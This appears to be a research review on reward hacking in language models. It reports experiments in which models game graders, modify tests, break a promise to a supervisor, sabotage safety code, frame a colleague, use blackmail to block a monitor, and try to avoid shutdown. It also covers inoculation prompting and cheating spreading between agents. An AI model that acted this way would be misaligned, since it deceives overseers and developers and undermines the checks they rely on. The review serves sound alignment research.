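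Two results from 2026 do not fit the simplest version of this reading well. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that giving a model permission to cheat in the training prompt limits the spread of misconduct, but using invented documents to instil the belief that cheating is acceptable does not. Both should have worked if all that mattered was how the character regarded cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model to have a particular character. The resulting models cheated less than the original on short tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", but about as often on impossible SWE-bench tasks.

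*RL creates split personas*, an essay without new experiments, offers an explanation for such differences. Rewarding cheating might teach a model both that cheating is fine in general and that cheating is fine in tasks like this. Training on other tasks would cancel much of the general lesson but leave part of the narrower one. The model could then have a good character in conversation and a bad one in difficult coding work. This fits the evidence better but makes the reading harder to test, because a character that appears only in coding tasks is hard to distinguish from a habit.

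### Where the predictions differ

All four readings predict that a model will cheat when a familiar loophole is available, so telling them apart requires changing the situation. Højmark and colleagues, for instance, changed what models believed about their graders. Each prediction below assumes that only one reading applies, but a real model may combine several. "Own aims" means aims that outlast the task. These are the hardest to test for because a model that has them may behave as any of the other readings predicts while it expects to gain from doing so.

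| Change in the situation | Habit | Reward-seeking | Own aims | Learned character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's beliefs about the grader change | Little change | Behaviour follows the new belief | Behaviour follows the new belief only if that helps the aim | Little change, unless the character is one that pleases graders |
| No grader is present | Cheating continues on tasks that resemble training | Unclear; the model may act as though in training | The model pursues its aim more freely | The model stays in character |
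| Developers declare cheating allowed during training | The model still learns to cheat, perhaps mainly when it has permission | The model still cheats when that pays | The aim stays the same | Cheating becomes obedience, so bad traits spread less |
| Developers close the loophole | The old exploit continues at first, then fades with training | The model switches to whatever now earns reward | The model looks for another route if its aim requires one | The model tries other kinds of cheating until training changes the character |
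| The task is unrelated | Little effect, apart from some spillover | The model tailors its work to any grader it suspects | The same aim appears wherever the model can advance it | Other misconduct appears that suits the character |

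## Do models act on what they believe the grader rewards?

A model that seeks reward and a model that aims to do what its developer asked can write the same date function and earn the same score. They should behave differently only when they believe the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, so the table of predictions begins with a change in the model's beliefs.

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how far its behaviour followed that belief. Their main subjects were checkpoints, copies of a model saved at four points during an o3 training run. OpenAI used this run to build up the model's capabilities and left out safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that it released.

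### Opposite beliefs in two copies

The easiest way to change a model's belief about what the grader rewards would be to write the grader's preference into the prompt, but models sometimes recognised this as a test. One model chose to follow the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that, so it looked obedient while trying to please a grader. Another took the stated preference for a trap.

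The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which gives a model a belief by training it on invented documents that assume the belief is true. One document was the transcript of a company meeting in which OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks. Another was a training manual for a fictional EU law that requires a certain kind of loop. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each belief. They left out any that showed an AI acting on a preference, because the model might then have copied that AI regardless of what anyone wanted.

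The preferences were about three choices in Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a comprehension (one compact line) or a longer loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or stop at the first one.

For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. The first copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the second learned the reverse. If the model follows its grader, the first copy will write more comprehensions than the second. If it follows its users, the second copy will write more. If it has a fixed habit, both copies will write about the same number.

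A simpler experiment that changed only the model's belief about the grader would be misleading, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They taught a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so they could not tell from it whom the model was trying to please. Teaching the model that the grader wants comprehensions but users want loops prevents this inference, because the model then has no reason to write comprehensions for users.

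### Models with a known target

To check the method on models with known targets, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of 100 short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For instance, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed.

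The method did less well with the user-pleasing version on three other sets of tasks, where that version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its new preference least thoroughly. Training had still moved it towards users on all four sets.

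The method therefore seems better at comparing two versions of a model than at showing whom a single model favours. A single model's result could also reflect a difference between the sets of documents, for example if those about the grader were more convincing. This matters less when the researchers give the same documents to an early and a late checkpoint and compare the results.

### A promise to a supervisor

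A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested a more consequential preference. In one coding task, the model can finish only by using a restricted file-editing tool. To get the necessary rights, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep its promise and admit that it can't finish, or break the promise and finish the task.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the opposite, that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

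| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise far less often in the second condition, where OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A model loyal to the leadership would have broken its promise more often in that condition.

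The last column uses the measure that Højmark and colleagues apply to their style experiments. A difference in percentage points can hide a strong effect, because a behaviour that already occurs 95 percent of the time can rise by only 5 points. They therefore compare odds, using logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If G is the grader, D the rival authority, f a behaviour and ¬f its opposite, the gap is

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f).

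R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the behaviour occurs in the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the rival prefers the opposite. R(G_¬f, D_f) is how often it occurs in the copy with those beliefs reversed. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If f is breaking the promise, the late checkpoint's gap is

ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.901 + 2.314 ≈ 4.2,

and the early checkpoint's gap is

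ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.405 + 1.153 ≈ 0.75.

Reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint, but only by about 2 at the early one. These figures are calculated from rounded rates and omit a small correction that the researchers add to keep the formula usable when a behaviour never or always occurs. With about 300 runs behind each rate, the correction would make little difference here.

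Before any documents were added, the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. It had apparently been acting as though finishing was what counted. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting point, and it mattered much less which authority was asking for honesty. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

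In one transcript, which the researchers chose because it is striking, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which an honest answer would fail. Just before making its false promise, it wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement."

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. Still, the promise task closely resembles the situations in the invented documents, which may have made the new beliefs unusually easy to apply.

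### Whether training increased it

The style experiments provide a broader test. Højmark and colleagues set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was a control, because a coding model has little reason to think about it. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs, three style choices and two directions. They then scored the style of the copies' code on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these place a small programming job inside a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but even there they scored only the code's style.

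Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings of the grader with another authority. For each pairing, the estimated probability that the gap had grown rounded to 100 percent. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if the late checkpoint had merely become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

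The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and the promise task, but on a set of more realistic programming exercises the probability of a rise was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on what the grader was compared with. On a task built around ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

More frequent recall, rather than a growing interest in graders, could also explain the wider gap. The late checkpoint mentioned what it had learned from the documents more often while reasoning, and a belief that doesn't come to mind may not affect behaviour. On the ten added tasks, the proportion of runs that mentioned it rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent among those with the longest reasoning. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this left at most 1.1 percent of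 the early checkpoint's runs on each of those tasks, which weakens the check.

Another explanation is that, as a model becomes a better programmer, it may simply associate rules about code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they have not yet done so.

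### After training on reward hacking

If cheating in training teaches a model only a habit, such as editing test files, its choice between loops and comprehensions should not depend more on what a grader likes than it did before. Redwood Research had trained two models that could be used to check this. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks had rewarded both for passing the unit tests by any means, and both had learned to modify the tests.

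On the short Python tasks, the gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three rivals, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The other two style choices showed the same trend on those tasks, as did most results on three other sets of tasks.

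Redwood Research independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b internalised the training more and reasoned about reward more openly, which fits the difference between the models. The documents also never mentioned the exploits the models had learned. A collection of narrow habits would not explain why training on one kind of cheating made unrelated stylistic choices depend more on the grader.

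The gpt-oss-120b version also kept some narrower habits. When the researchers asked it a plain question about what users prefer, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 cases because it tried to look the answer up in a code repository, on the web or in another source it couldn't reach. Højmark and colleagues see this as the same search for information about the grader that the model learned in training.

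### How far the belief experiment reaches

The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run of one family of models without safety training. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not how sensitive the released o3 was, or whether other companies' training has the same effect. Almost all the tasks involved coding, and most were short. The researchers found that models recalled implanted beliefs less reliably in complex settings, which matter most for agents doing long projects.

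The implants were also imperfect. When the researchers asked the leadership-pleasing model directly which style EU law preferred, it answered correctly only 27 percent of the time and often gave the leadership's preference instead. After training on the EU documents alone, the same model answered correctly every time. Whom a model is trying to please can therefore affect which beliefs it recalls, as well as how it acts on them. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a further sign of whom the model is trying to please, but it also means the gap doesn't measure motivation alone. They didn't check broadly whether the finetuning had changed the models in unrelated ways.

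The results are evidence against the view that o3's training produced only habits. But the results couldn't show whether the late checkpoint wanted the grader's approval as an end or as a means to another aim, even if the belief about what the grader rewards had been implanted perfectly, because the model would follow the grader in either case.

### Signs of a grader inside Claude

Implanting beliefs in a model shows how it behaves when it thinks its grader has particular preferences. Anthropic has also looked for signs that its models think about graders during ordinary training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early versions of the model that speculated about what a grader would check, on tasks that gave no clear sign of grading. In one case, a user wanted a lesson to go live automatically on a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. Instead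 of asking the user, the model guessed that the grader's clock might be set earlier. Such guesses can be wrong. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents held mistaken beliefs about a scorer.

Anthropic saw no clear cases of this open speculation in the finished model. It also searched for silent cases with a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In about 5 percent of the training episodes sampled, these descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned. In 0.5 percent of all sampled episodes, the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to game the grader, although some of those prompts did refer to grading. Anthropic doesn't treat either figure as precise. The tool can produce false descriptions, and it could have missed cases because the researchers applied it to only fifty points in each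 episode.

These signs don't show that thinking about a grader affects what the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a single model, describes an attempt to find out whether it does. The researchers studied another version of that model, focusing on coding environments where they judged that it could easily exploit a model-based grader. Signs of grader awareness were common in these environments and increased over training. Usually the model seemed only to recognise that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions.

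The researchers identified the internal pattern by comparing the model's activity on a phrase about writing code with its activity on versions of the phrase that mentioned grading. When they suppressed the pattern while the model worked, the model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or say it was following the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, which fits the researchers' belief that the graders had encouraged these habits.

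This is causal evidence that a representation of the grader helps to produce rewarded behaviour, and it doesn't depend on invented documents. But the effects were small and mainly concerned how the model presented its work rather than how it solved the problems. The experiment also didn't set the grader against the user, so it can't show which the model would choose. The researchers didn't test whether strengthening the representation would make the model cheat more, which Anthropic describes as the more direct test.

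Another result suggests that habit still plays a part. Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work, so the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like that work. The model's self-presentation habits became less common, but its awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also have triggered the habits.

### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

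The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). Denison and colleagues trained a version of Claude on tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to its own reward function. By Alex Turner's count, the model modified the function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner thinks the 2022 argument predicted this, because a model that valued its reward signal above all else would have taken such an easy opportunity more often.

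The result conflicts less with the 2026 experiments than it seems to. Denison and colleagues measured how often a model takes control of its score, while Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model tries to satisfy whoever assigns the score. A model could do a great deal to earn a high score without ever tampering with the score itself. The 2024 experiment also used an older model. METR later saw o3 replace the function that evaluated its solutions, without any step-by-step encouragement from the testers.

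Turner has set out what a published result would have to show to refute the prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a "reward optimizer". It would have to meet three conditions:

1. When the model has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks.
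2. This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
3. The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The 2026 results don't meet this standard. The late checkpoint's 87 percent doesn't satisfy the first condition, because the model had to choose between honesty and completing the task, so reward and task completion both favoured breaking the promise. The style experiments don't make the model choose between reward and task completion either, because a function can work equally well with a loop or a comprehension.

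A simpler test in the same study comes closer. The user asks for an odd number, but a note attached to the prompt shows that a grader will reward an even one. In one transcript, a late checkpoint ignored the user and gave an even number. Across the study's tests that state or reveal the grader's preference in the task, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 and 42 percent of transcripts. Those rates are high for models that are supposed to serve users, but well below 70 percent.

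The o3 checkpoints more plausibly meet the second condition because they came from an actual reinforcement learning run at a leading company, and the invented documents described what graders reward without showing the models how to respond. Redwood Research's models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but in environments where they could edit the tests.

The third condition is the hardest for the 2026 experiments to meet. Writing code that a grader rewards doesn't change the reward signal, and the promise-breaking model deceived a supervisor, not the grader. Some o3 checkpoints searched for grading scripts and read them, but reading a script doesn't change a score. Redwood Research's models did learn to edit their tests, which is closer to what Turner has in mind. After the researchers added the invented documents, though, the gpt-oss-120b version edited the test file in only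 2 percent of runs on a task with an impossible test, and the Kimi version did so in 13 percent.

Turner's prediction therefore still holds, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. A model can meet their definition without ever interfering with its score. Turner's definition requires a model to at least attempt to interfere, but not to have an explicit concept of reward. The late o3 checkpoint can fit Højmark and colleagues' definition without fitting Turner's.

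Turner also predicts that such a model would not arise spontaneously. To refute this, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour didn't come from training text about AIs that seek reward. They could repeat the result with a model that had never been trained on such text, remove the stereotype from a model that had, or trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone. Neither the belief experiment nor Anthropic's work on Claude did any of these, so models may still learn reward-seeking from such text, as Turner suggests.

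## Does learned cheating spread to other misconduct?

If models can pick up reward-seeking from text about AI, they might also learn from their training text that those who cheat also lie, sabotage and cover their tracks. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad misconduct. A habit of special-casing tests should have no effect where there are no tests, so if misconduct spreads to such settings, that is evidence that training taught the model more than a habit.

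### Sabotage after training on exploits

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about three ways to fool a set of Python tests. Code can stop the test program early with a signal that means success, return an object that counts as equal to anything (as o3 did in one of METR's tasks), or add a settings file that makes the testing software report failures as passes.

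The model learned about these exploits either from its prompt or from invented documents. MacDiarmid and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, chosen because the exploits worked on them. As expected, the model learned to cheat. The training did not reward misconduct outside the coding tasks.

On other tests, the model nevertheless reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' values. When it worked on safety research through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs. After Anthropic gave it ordinary safety training based on chat conversations, the misconduct disappeared from tests that resembled chats but continued when the model worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026)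 reports that up to 70 percent of the misconduct remained on some of the agent tests.

This result favours the character reading, because helping malicious strangers suits a generally bad character but serves no obvious aim of the model's own. Sabotaging safety research, by contrast, could also serve an aim such as avoiding detection.

### Cheating on harmless tasks

The exploits in Anthropic's experiment were at least a kind of sabotage. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used much milder examples, in which an assistant games the stated measure on small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. The researchers used supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers and involves no reward. The models then cheated on new tasks. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, although not every finetuned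 model showed such wider misconduct.

The examples contained nothing harmful for GPT-4.1 to copy, so it must have associated gaming a measure with worse behaviour. Training on similar examples without the cheating did not have this effect. The character reading again fits best, but the association may not be specific to cheating. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treated even these answers as ill-intentioned.

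Wang et al. found a weaker effect with realistic coding data. When they trained GPT-4o to imitate transcripts of reward hacking on coding tasks, it scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment. But it became more deceptive, and the internal pattern they had linked to a toxic character became more active.

### Consistent cheating, inconsistent misconduct

Outside researchers couldn't examine Anthropic's model or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI rebuilt the experiment with public ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss and made the same three exploits available. When they described the exploits in the prompt but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models' only information about the exploits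 came from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither gpt-oss model did.

Most of the wider misconduct appeared on two of the six tests. In one, the model is an assistant at a trading firm. If one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, the firm will expand its AI programme, which would give the model more influence. The model can frame someone by inventing a violation. In the other test, a company is about to install a system that would detect misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent the installation.

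Two runs of Olmo 7B with the same settings framed the colleague 65 and 39 percent of the time. The two runs of the larger Olmo model did so 25 and 15 percent of the time. The run that reached 65 percent averaged only 12.8 percent across all six tests, and the framing test accounts for more than four fifths of that average. The increase in misconduct is also less certain than it looks, because a comparison model trained without working exploits drifted slightly in the same direction.

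Golechha and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear ill intent, because Anthropic's original graders had sometimes wrongly marked smaller models' gibberish or confusion as misconduct. The stricter standard probably lowered the rates, but it makes the remaining cases more convincing. These cases fit a bad character or a model that seeks influence better than they fit a habit of cheating on tests. But they were so uneven that they suggest the models hadn't acquired a single new character that they showed in every situation.

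In a later reproduction, *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding puzzles with faulty tests and described the exploits in the prompt. Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. The timing links the misconduct to the cheating rather than to reinforcement learning in general.

### Reinforcement learning alone

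In a July 2026 experiment, researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders, without the documents or the hints. The models had to discover the exploits by trial and error.

The researchers found many cases of cheating. In one set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b faced many tests that it couldn't overwrite or special-case, so they expected it to need a new idea for each task. Instead, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always signalled success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning beforehand.

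Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with the monitoring system, as it had before the training. Conversations with the models and automated audits found nothing new either.

The cheating spread to unfamiliar tasks, but unevenly. On one task that measured how fast a model could run a set of calculations, the model learned to work out the answers before the timer started. In a maze task, the models could have searched the computer for the file that calculated their reward. They rarely looked, but they exploited the file when they found it. The researchers concluded that training had mainly taught the models a set of exploits and a slight drive to use them.

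This result favours the habit reading, with some reward-seeking, because a determined reward-seeker would have searched for the file more often. Still, Højmark and colleagues found that reward-hacking training made versions of the same two models more responsive to a grader's preferences. A model can respond to those preferences without searching hard for new ways to exploit the grader.

OpenAI researchers also found no misconduct when they ran two of Anthropic's tests on one of their own models, which often seemed to seek reward. However, the model had rarely managed to cheat successfully during training. Another researcher recalled that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating had failed and gone unpublished. If so, cheating may spread to other misconduct less easily than published experiments suggest.

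### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Starting model | Source of the exploits | Training | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Pretrained Anthropic model | Prompt or invented documents | Reinforcement learning | Consistent |
| Taylor and colleagues | Several existing models | Examples of cheating | Imitation | Some models only |
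| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss | Prompt or invented documents | Reinforcement learning | Inconsistent |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompt | Reinforcement learning | Clear increase |
| July 2026 experiment | gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | Reinforcement learning | Almost none |

Invented documents can't be essential to wider misconduct, because Llama became misaligned without them. But in every experiment that produced wider misconduct, the researchers either described the exploits to the model or showed it examples. A description presents the three tricks as instances of reward hacking, which the model may already associate with bad behaviour. A model that discovers each trick on its own may learn them as separate techniques. If so, the character reading applies when the model recognises what it is doing as cheating, and the habit reading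 applies otherwise.

The July researchers tried to test this by adding a prompt that called reward hacking a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. If cheating spreads because the model sees it as wrong, it should have spread more when the model cheated despite the warning. The models cheated less at first, then returned to cheating without mentioning the warning, and showed almost no increase in wider misconduct. This counts against the character reading, but not decisively, because the models were already cheating when the researchers added the warning and may have learned to ignore it.

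The choice of model could matter too. Both gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them to imitate bad examples. But their developers had already post-trained them, which may have taught them not to associate clever exploits with malice, whereas Anthropic started with a model that had only been pretrained. This can't be the whole explanation either, since Llama had also been post-trained.

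The variety of tricks might also explain the difference. The models in the Anthropic and AISI experiments could memorise three tricks that worked on every task, while the July models needed many. The July researchers had expected variety to encourage a more general disposition, but their results suggest the opposite, if variety had any effect. AISI suspected that a penalty for keeping the trained model close to the original also mattered. With a larger penalty, Olmo more often cheated without mentioning it in its reasoning, which might limit what it learned about itself. The July experiment used no such penalty, so the penalty can't explain the July result.

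To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by describing the exploits to only half of a set of otherwise identical models.

### Permission to cheat

Researchers have varied whether the model has permission to cheat. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model that it may cheat, or even ask it to, but only during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still learned to cheat. Anthropic has since used the technique in training Claude.

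*Shallow Beliefs* confirmed the effect in Llama. When training prompts included statements such as "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same on misconduct tests as models that never had.

The grader rewarded the same exploits in both conditions, so permission should have made no difference if the exploits alone caused the wider misconduct. Of the four readings, only the character reading predicted a difference, so the wider misconduct seems to depend partly on the meaning the model attaches to cheating.

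Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming answers that all hard-coded the result of one visible test. When the training prompts asked for code that passed only that test, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained without that request. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The technique reduced the cheating itself in this study, whereas in Anthropic's experiment it mainly stopped the cheating from spreading to other misconduct.

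Tan and colleagues compared the effects of similarly worded instructions while training a model to write insecure code. An instruction saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. They also tried prompts that would describe the behaviour only to a model that knew a certain invented fact. These prompts worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

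But an instruction's meaning may matter for reasons that have nothing to do with character. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. If a prompt asks for code that special-cases five dates, the model already tends to produce it and has little left to learn. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five comparisons. However, a worked example of hard-coding drew no cheating from one model, Mixtral, yet was still an effective inoculation. In an experiment on flattery, changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" made a prompt much less effective, which is hard to explain by meaning alone.

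In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then praised reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never read the documents. Some of this difference existed before the model learned to cheat.

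Documents could still shape what the model learned from cheating. When they linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a link the researchers had invented, Llama made more such judgements after it learned to cheat. The researchers propose that the documents could add a new association but not override the old one between cheating and bad behaviour. If so, what the model learns from cheating depends on what it associates with cheating during training, and asking the model for its opinion doesn't reliably reveal those associations.

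AISI's results with inoculation were unclear. On the two tests where Olmo 7B misbehaved most, misconduct rates were highest after training with prompts that encouraged cheating. This is weak evidence against inoculation, because the rates were low and Golechha and colleagues later suspected that one of their training settings had suppressed wider misconduct.

### When the misconduct comes back

Giving a model permission to misbehave during training may also hide misconduct instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well on standard questions when it had no instruction, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as a request to be direct and honest. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model. The trained model had apparently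 learned to behave badly when it saw an instruction roughly like the one used in training.

Even an instruction that means the opposite of the training prompt can trigger the trained behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to identify as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question about its name. They then trained new models on the same data, adding a prompt about adopting unexpected characters when role-playing. The new models gave the name nearly every time with that prompt and almost never without it. Several also gave the name when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

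*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts revived the suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model into an internal state closer to the one produced by the training prompt. This similarity predicted the strength of the effect better than similarity between the prompts' text did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried a variant that marks the bad behaviour with an invented word. Every prompt tested that contained the word increased misconduct, and prompts that negated it often did too.

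These results weaken the claim that the model understands permission as a person would. A person who had cheated only because a teacher allowed it wouldn't start cheating when told not to. The results fit better with the idea that the model has a split character, good in some contexts and bad in others.

Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning or reward cheating in any of their experiments, however, and their results suggest that Anthropic's training is less vulnerable. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had written itself, the original instruction triggered misalignment in 11.6 percent of responses, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the answers. Other instructions triggered none. In a different model, training on written reasoning as well as answers also helped. In reinforcement learning, models usually train on their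 own answers and on written reasoning. The researchers add that reward hacking may be easier to excuse than insecure code or a Hitler persona, because models associate it less strongly with evil.

The same problem affects tests that find no misconduct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, even when 90 percent of the training examples were insecure code. But when a prompt asked for answers in a coding format, a quarter of the answers were misaligned. The July experiment's models might also misbehave on questions that look more like their training tasks. The experiment's agentic tests make this less likely but don't rule it out.

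### Copying a teammate's cheat

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents puzzles from *ImpossibleBench* with one wrong test, along with similar instructions not to cheat. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

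In the study's most striking comparison, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and 4 percent cheated after seeing only honest work. This gap exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents were not randomly assigned to see one. The record contained their teammates' actual submissions, so agents who saw only honest work were on teams where nobody had just cheated successfully, perhaps because their puzzles were harder to cheat on. In the first round, when every record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated.

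Vaid's later experiments made a fairer comparison by controlling what the record contained. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in the original comparison. It raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is large, but its size depends on the model and its baseline cheating rate.

Some agents cheated because they believed the resulting code would be accepted. When agents working alone were told in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such sentence did so. This favours reward-seeking, since agents cheated more often when told what the grader would accept. They may also have taken acceptance as permission, and they often cited acceptance in their reasoning.

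Disapproval had less effect than either explanation would suggest. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. The record contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass, and the agents could run the visible tests to confirm that it worked. Some of the cheating may therefore be ordinary imitation of a method.

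The influence of seeing an accepted cheat faded once the agents lost the context. In the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen one cheated on a new puzzle, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The models' parameters never changed, so the agents had not learned a new aim or character. Vaid measured only cheating, so the study doesn't show whether copying a cheat leads to lying or sabotage.

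Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied agents that had learned to cheat while being trained only to write code. When the researchers asked these agents to write plans for other agents, the plans sometimes included the exploits. Llama-3.3-70B produced cheating code on 41 percent of problems when it could exchange feedback with one of these planners, and on none with an untrained planner. This suggests that the planner had learned the exploit as a general strategy, because a narrow habit of writing certain code wouldn't obviously carry over to advice in plain English. However, the planner had also learned how the exploits worked from documents about the testing software.

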